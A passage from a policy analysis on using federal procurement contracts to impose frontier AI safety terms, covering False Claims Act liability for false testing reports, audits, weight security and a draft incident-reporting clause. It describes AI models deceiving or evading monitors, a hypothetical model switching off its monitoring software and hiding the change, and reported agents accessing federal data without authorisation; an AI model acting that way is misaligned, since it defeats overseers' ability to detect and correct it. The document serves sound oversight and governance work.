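5. For serious misconduct, an agency can exclude the vendor from new contracts across the executive branch. A suspension is temporary while officials investigate. A debarment generally lasts up to three years.

Officials may suspend or debar a vendor only to protect the government, not to punish, and the vendor gets a chance to respond. Exclusion doesn't automatically end existing contracts. An agency head can also make an exception for a compelling reason, and would be tempted to if thousands of staff depended on the vendor's model. The threat of debarment is therefore less credible against a frontier developer than against a supplier the government could easily replace.

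None of these remedies reliably stops harm before it happens, or protects the developer's private customers afterwards.

### A false statement about model testing

The False Claims Act applies when a company knowingly submits a false claim for government payment or makes a false statement material to such a claim. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim, which ranged from $14,308 to $28,619 in 2025. The act also covers a company that causes someone else to submit a false claim, so a developer that gives a contractor a false test report could be liable even without a federal contract.

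Suppose the vendor reports that outside experts spent 400 hours testing the model for biological risks, when it had only run a short automated test on an older version. It then sends the agency 12 monthly invoices of $500,000 each. Whether the vendor acted "knowingly" depends on what its staff knew or avoided finding out.

| What happened inside the company | Does it meet the knowledge test? |
|---|---|
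| The manager who signed the report knew the experts had done no testing | Yes: actual knowledge |
| The manager suspected a problem and avoided asking | Yes: deliberate ignorance |
| The manager ignored clear warnings and signed without checking | Yes: reckless disregard |
| The manager relied on careful records that contained an unnoticed error | Probably not: an honest mistake |

The government doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company itself believed, not what a reasonable company might have believed. A vendor that honestly misreads a vague term such as "best practices" therefore has a good defence. But a vendor whose emails show that it thought it was breaking the term can't rely on a more convenient reading that its lawyers found later.

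The false statement must also be material, meaning that it had a natural tendency to influence payment. A contract can label the testing term as material, as OMB recommends for its unbiased AI principles, but the label isn't decisive, and a court would also look at how the agency behaved. The government would have a strong case if the agency had rejected another vendor for skipping the same tests. Under *Escobar*, the case would be much weaker if the agency had kept paying in full while knowing that the tests had been skipped.

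If a court found that the untested service was worth $1.5 million less than the agency paid, triple damages would be $4.5 million. Twelve penalties would bring the total to about $4.7 million to $4.8 million. If the court treated the service as worthless, the total could exceed $18 million. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earned $18 million in less than three hours. The investigation and the damage to its reputation might deter a frontier developer more than the money would.

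### Cybersecurity settlements

The closest precedents for this kind of case involve false claims about cybersecurity. The Justice Department has announced these settlements, among others:

| Company or university | Year | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules |
| Penn State | 2024 | $1.25 million | Failed to implement required controls |
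| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Failed to meet security rules and reported an inflated score |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a system that lacked required controls |
| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold genetic sequencers with insecure software |

MORSECORP's case is the most like the example. The defence contractor gave itself a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the correct score was −142, but it didn't update the score until June 2023, after the government issued a subpoena. An AI vendor that kept using a favourable safety score after its own staff found a serious error would take a similar risk.

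In the Illumina case, the government argued that the company's claims were false whether or not anyone had breached the sequencers. A vendor might likewise be liable for a false testing report even if its model never hurt anyone.

Settlements don't establish how a court would have ruled, and judges may find AI cases harder. The defence contractors had to meet a published list of controls, but experts still disagree about what counts as an adequate test of a frontier model. A precise promise, such as 400 hours of expert testing on the version delivered, would be easier to enforce than a promise that the model is safe.

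Regulators have also penalised false claims about AI under other laws. In 2024 two investment advisers paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 in penalties for misleading statements about how they used AI. That case concerned investor protection rather than the safety of a model bought by the government.

### Who can enforce the terms

The contracting officer is the main enforcer of a contract, with help from the technical staff who use the product. Inspectors general can investigate, and the Justice Department can bring a False Claims Act case. All of them work for the executive branch, so a safeguard may go unenforced if an administration loses interest in it.

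Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a government contract, because they aren't parties to it and courts rarely let outsiders sue merely because a contract benefits them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug companies for overcharging its clinics under pricing agreements the companies had signed with the federal government. Wright noted that an appeals court had also refused to let an employee sue under an early presidential order against discrimination by contractors.

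If a benefits agency's chatbot gave someone harmful advice, that person couldn't sue the vendor simply for failing to report earlier incidents to the agency, though they might have a separate claim under consumer protection or injury law. A safety organisation that discovered a test report was missing could complain to the agency or the press but couldn't make the vendor produce it. A competitor can protest how an agency awards a contract, but it usually can't enforce the winner's promises afterwards.

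Whistleblowers are the main exception, because the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An engineer who knew that a developer had invented its test results could start a case without waiting for officials to notice. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that these suits are unconstitutional, although several appeals courts had upheld them.

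A whistleblower needs evidence of a knowing falsehood connected to payment; an ordinary breach of contract isn't enough. The government can also ask a court to dismiss the case over the whistleblower's objection, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that judges should usually grant the request if the government gives a reasonable argument. An administration that opposed a safeguard could therefore stop enforcing it and also try to end a private case.

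## Which safety requirements a contract with a frontier developer could carry

Agencies have less legal freedom to impose a condition the further it reaches beyond the product they buy. The table ranks seven possible safety terms by how far they reach into the company, starting with the least.

| Term | Do developers already do it? | How the agency could check | Cost to the developer | Main risk it reduces |
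|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Mostly; California also requires it | Repeat some of the tests | Low | Staff rely on a model with known flaws |
| Notice of incidents and changes | Partly; California requires reports to the state | Signed statements at fixed dates | Low, apart from embarrassment | Staff keep using a model that has become dangerous |
| Security of model weights | Partly, and unevenly | Inspections and simulated attacks | Moderate to high | Theft by criminals or a foreign state |
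| Government testing before deployment | Some do, voluntarily | Officials run the tests | Moderate: staff time and delay | A model gives real help with cyberattacks or weapons |
| A published safety framework that the company follows | Most publish one; California requires it of large developers | Compare the company's decisions with the text | Low until it delays a release | Competition leads the company to cut corners |
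| Outside audit | Six companies have promised one | Read the report and check the auditor's independence | Moderate | The company's other safety claims are wrong |
| Limits on training or internal use | Occasionally, by choice | Access to computing records and staff | Possibly billions of dollars | Loss of control or misuse before any release |

Requirements for documentation, notices, security and government testing can apply to a single model. An agency needs a better reason to ask for a safety framework, an audit or a limit on training, because these concern how the developer works as a company.

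### Documentation and notice

A documentation term would require the vendor to report on the exact version of the model it delivers. Developers already publish system cards, so the term adds something only if it asks for details that a card can omit. The most useful details are which dangerous capabilities the vendor tested for, how long the testers had, whether they could test the model without its filters, and whether the vendor changed the model afterwards. An agency with technical staff could then repeat a few of the tests. A vendor that has done the work can write the report with little effort, and an empty section would show where a vendor hasn't.

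A notice term would require the vendor to report dangerous incidents and changes that weaken its safeguards. GSA's clause already requires notice of weakened guardrails, though only after the vendor identifies the change. Compliance is hard to verify, because an agency that receives no notice can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the vendor failed to report it.

### Security of the weights

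Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. A security term would require the vendor to protect every copy of the purchased model against a specified class of attacker, limit which employees can access the weights, and allow inspections. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A contract could require one of these levels instead of "reasonable" security.

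The burden on the developer depends heavily on the level of security required. Stopping ordinary criminals mostly takes good security practices that a large company should have anyway. Protection against a determined foreign intelligence service could require isolating machines in ways that slow the developer's own research. But a developer probably keeps the purchased model on the same systems as its other models, so better security for one could protect them all.

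Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 already directs the Pentagon to develop a similar framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering with training data and the theft of AI systems, and prioritise the most capable systems. Congress wanted it to build on existing programmes such as CMMC, but the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside checks in July 2026, so the department may have trouble verifying compliance. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models.

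Neither section binds a developer until the Pentagon writes a contract clause. Congress could specify the clause or set a deadline in the 2027 defence bill, which was still pending in early December 2026.

### Government testing before deployment

A contract could require the developer to let government experts test a model for a fixed period before agency staff start using it. The experts would need to test the model both with and without its filters, because a skilled attacker may find a way around the filters. The developer would have to provide technical help and possibly wait for the tests to finish, and the government would need expertise that many agencies lack.

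The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, already has some of these experts and tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to get access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's researchers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can find problems a developer has missed, but a company could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

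President Trump added a second voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The order works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies.
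3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the two sides choose together.

Officials had until 1 August to set this up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists earlier deadlines of 2 July for protecting military and national security systems.

The order is weaker than an earlier draft. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the draft asked for 90 days of access. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR considers the signed, voluntary version a workable start.

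The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons might not qualify. The order also expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works, because many details were still confidential in August, according to Tucker (2026) in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

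An agency could still make participation a condition of a purchase, as Tillipman foresaw, because a developer that refused could sell to everyone else. Developers may already face some pressure to participate. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Executive Order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"* warns them that declining could put them at an informal disadvantage in competing for government AI contracts. An explicit scoring rule would be fairer, because companies would know how much participation counted and could protest if an agency applied the rule badly.

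### Safety frameworks and outside audits

In a safety framework, a developer commits to test for certain dangers and to adopt stronger safeguards or withhold a model if it finds them. A contract term would require the vendor to publish a framework, follow it, and warn the agency before weakening it. Complying would be easy until the framework required delaying a profitable release, which is when the term would matter most. The vendor could avoid the delay by rewriting its framework, so the contract should hold the vendor to the version in force at signing, at least for the purchased model.

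Frontier developers made broader promises on 29 September 2026. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of them. Each company promised to:

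- monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
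- name an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports

The accord covers more of what a company does than any federal purchasing rule so far, because it includes training and isn't limited to products the government buys. But it is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

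The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed several with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
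| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over limits on military use.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, but the scope of their work is a bigger weakness. They are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that follows weak standards.

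Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is a good one. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether the independent evaluations that Anthropic allows will provide meaningful oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable to the accord as a path to self-regulation but also thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

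A contract could set the date for an audit of the product an agency buys, bar auditors with other business ties to the developer, list the tests, and require the vendor to send the agency the full report.

Developers may eventually agree on a common tester. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all support independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagree about Washington's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). If the body is created, a contracting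 officer could ask for its report instead of designing an audit.

President Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026) also dates from 29 September. It gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the term, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The definition could matter for safety if later contracts use it to specify which products their terms cover.

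### Limits on training and internal use

The most intrusive terms would restrict what a developer does with a model before selling it. For example, a vendor might promise not to let a new model carry out AI research inside the company until the model passes certain tests, or to pause training if a dangerous capability appears.

Companies sometimes choose not to train a model. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Altman told CNBC in September that OpenAI's efforts to pace its progress included "sometimes not training a model". A federal customer would struggle to check a promise not to train a model without access to the developer's computing records and staff. Keeping the promise could cost the developer far more than its federal sales are worth, and a court would probably see the requirement as regulation of the company rather than a condition of the purchase.

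A narrower limit is more realistic. Developers use their own models to write and review software, including the software around the products they sell. An agency could require the vendor to have a person review any change an unreleased model makes to the code or filters of the government's product before it takes effect. This would restrict internal use only where it affects what the agency bought. The vendor could keep a log for the agency to inspect.

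### A clause on serious misbehaviour

Notice of incidents is probably the best term to start with, because it is cheap and closely tied to the product. In plain words, a clause might read:

1. The vendor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a purchased model has seriously misbehaved.
2. A model seriously misbehaves if, outside a test designed to provoke it, it does any of the following:
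   - breaks into a computer system, or tries to
   - deceives or evades the people or software monitoring it
   - gives someone substantial help towards a weapon that could kill many people
   - causes, or nearly causes, a death, a serious injury or a major failure of an essential service
3. A purchased model is any version that agency staff can use under this contract. The duty applies wherever the misbehaviour happens, including inside the vendor's company and with other customers.
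4. The report must describe what happened, which versions have the fault and what the agency should do until the vendor fixes it. The vendor may leave out customers' names and instructions for reproducing the fault.
5. Every six months, a senior executive must sign a statement that lists all such incidents or confirms that the vendor knows of none.
6. The agency may not treat a prompt report as a breach of contract in itself.

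The 72-hour reporting limit comes from M-24-18, but this clause defines incidents by the model's behaviour. If a model hid its actions from its monitors, that would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The clause excludes deliberately provoked misbehaviour because red-teamers produce it constantly, and reporting every case would make serious incidents harder to notice.

Paragraph 5 addresses vendors that don't report faults. A missing statement is easy to notice, and an executive who signs a false one could expose the company to a False Claims Act case. Paragraph 6 gives the vendor less reason to hide a fault, although the agency could still suspend the model over it.

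The clause covers only what the vendor learns. The Pentagon's version of Claude ran where Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so in a case like that the agency would have to find incidents itself and report them to the vendor.

### A fault in a model the government hasn't bought

Suppose an agency uses model A while the vendor develops a stronger successor, B, that no customer can use yet. During ordinary coding work inside the company, B switches off the software that monitors it and hides the change.

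The vendor has no duty to report this under the clause, because B isn't a purchased model. Yet the agency may have good reason to care, since A could have the same fault. Two additions would help:

7. If any of the vendor's models seriously misbehaves and a purchased model may share the cause, the vendor must test the purchased model within 14 days and send the agency the results.
8. Before the agency switches to a new model, the vendor must disclose any serious misbehaviour by that model during its development.

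| Situation | Original clause | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| A has done the same thing in ordinary use | Vendor must report | Vendor must report |
| The fault may come from training data that A shares, but nobody has checked A | No duty | Vendor must test A and send the results |
| A does the same thing, but only in a test designed to provoke it | No duty | Vendor must send the results |
| The vendor offers B to the agency six months later | No clear duty | Vendor must disclose the incident before the switch |
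| A can't share the cause, and the vendor never sells B | No duty | No duty |
| B breaks into a government website | No duty | No duty unless A may share the cause |

The duty to test matters because, under the original clause, a vendor benefits from not checking A. Both additions concern the quality of something the agency uses or is about to use, so they should be much easier to defend in court than a duty to report every fault in every model.

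A contract could require the vendor to report any unauthorised access to federal systems by any of its models. The agency would be the victim, so it would have a stronger claim to know than an ordinary customer. Nextgov, a news site about federal technology, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. The original clause would have covered this only if agencies had bought the model responsible. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases of illegal access involving AI, but the main computer-crime law generally requires that a person acted intentionally.

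The remaining case, in which A can't share the cause and the vendor never sells B, might not reach anyone in the federal government. The vendor might still have to report it to California, because the state's law covers some models that deceive their developers, even if nobody has bought them. An agency could ask for copies of reports the vendor already sends to a state. This would cost almost nothing but would last only as long as the state law.

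### Risks that arise before a sale

The main objection to using procurement for frontier safety is that purchase terms apply to delivered products, while some of the most serious risks arise during training and internal use. A developer could train a model with dangerous hacking skills and use it in its own research for months before offering it to any customer. In that time, a spy could steal the weights or the model could act against its developer's wishes, and no agency would have a contract covering the model.

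The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows that such decisions can have little connection to a federal purchase. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Duball, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack, and executives had called for faster testing. A class action now accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law. A contracting officer would not normally have known about the staff's warnings or had any say over the testing schedule.

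The simplest reply open to supporters of procurement is that a developer's models share data, methods, staff and security systems, so contract terms for one model can expose or fix problems in others. The duty to test model A after model B misbehaves works this way. This reply holds for faults that carry over between models and for the theft of weights, but not for a danger that exists only in the unreleased model.

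Agencies can judge the supplier as well as the product. Before awarding a contract, a contracting officer must find that the company is "responsible", which includes having the necessary organisation, controls and record of integrity. Under Part 9 of the FAR, the officer can set special standards when a purchase needs them, as long as the solicitation states them and they apply to every bidder. An agency that planned to use AI for sensitive work could ask bidders to show that they monitor their models during training. The standard would still have to fit the agency's needs, and would mainly apply before the award.

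An agency could also build on the September accord by giving credit to bidders that promise in the contract to keep its commitments, and by asking them for a yearly statement that they have done so. The accord's moral obligation covering training would then have some legal force. But a vendor can easily keep a vague promise, and one of the accord's two January commitments is only to "aim to hold" a board committee meeting. Requiring bidders to have signed the accord would also exclude Microsoft, which isn't among the six signatories and which many agencies rely on for Copilot.

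Testing under the June order can begin while a model is still in development, so the government can examine it earlier than it could through an ordinary purchase. But the 30 days of access come shortly before release, when the developer may already have used the model internally for some time.

These replies justify using contracts to learn more about what happens inside developers. But contracts don't let the government stop a developer from training or using a model it never intends to sell. A company can also escape the terms by giving up federal sales. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The vice president instead praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive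 order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### Whether heavy terms drive vendors away

Critics also worry that stricter terms could lead developers to stop selling to the government, an argument the Foundation for American Innovation made against GSA's draft clause. Federal sales are probably only about 1% of frontier developers' revenue, so the developers could afford to leave. They might also sell agencies an older model that already met the terms and keep the newest for private customers. Federal staff would then have weaker tools, including for cyber defence, and the safeguards would cover the less dangerous model.

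The risk that a developer will give up federal business depends on what the contract requires. A developer that already writes system cards and has promised to hire an auditor is unlikely to abandon a large customer because it must submit a test report or an incident notice, but it might well leave over a limit on training. Agencies could also reduce the burden of compliance by accepting one set of evidence across the government, as FedRAMP does for cloud security, so that a vendor goes through CAISI's tests once rather than for each buyer.

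The opposite danger is that demanding terms favor the largest companies. If an outside audit cost $1 million, that would be about 0.0015% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 10% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $10 million. Large developers might welcome a requirement that their smaller rivals couldn't afford. Small companies raised similar objections to CMMC.

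But few small companies train frontier models, so those most at risk are the ones that build products on another company's model. A clause can protect them by placing the duties on the developer and requiring the smaller company only to pass on the developer's reports. Small companies that train their own models could be exempt unless a model is unusually capable.

The June order's "covered frontier model" category has drawbacks as a threshold for contract terms, because the tests behind it are classified and measure only cyber capabilities. A small company would have to ask the government whether its model qualified before it knew which terms applied. A public threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would be easier to apply but would miss a small model with dangerous capabilities.
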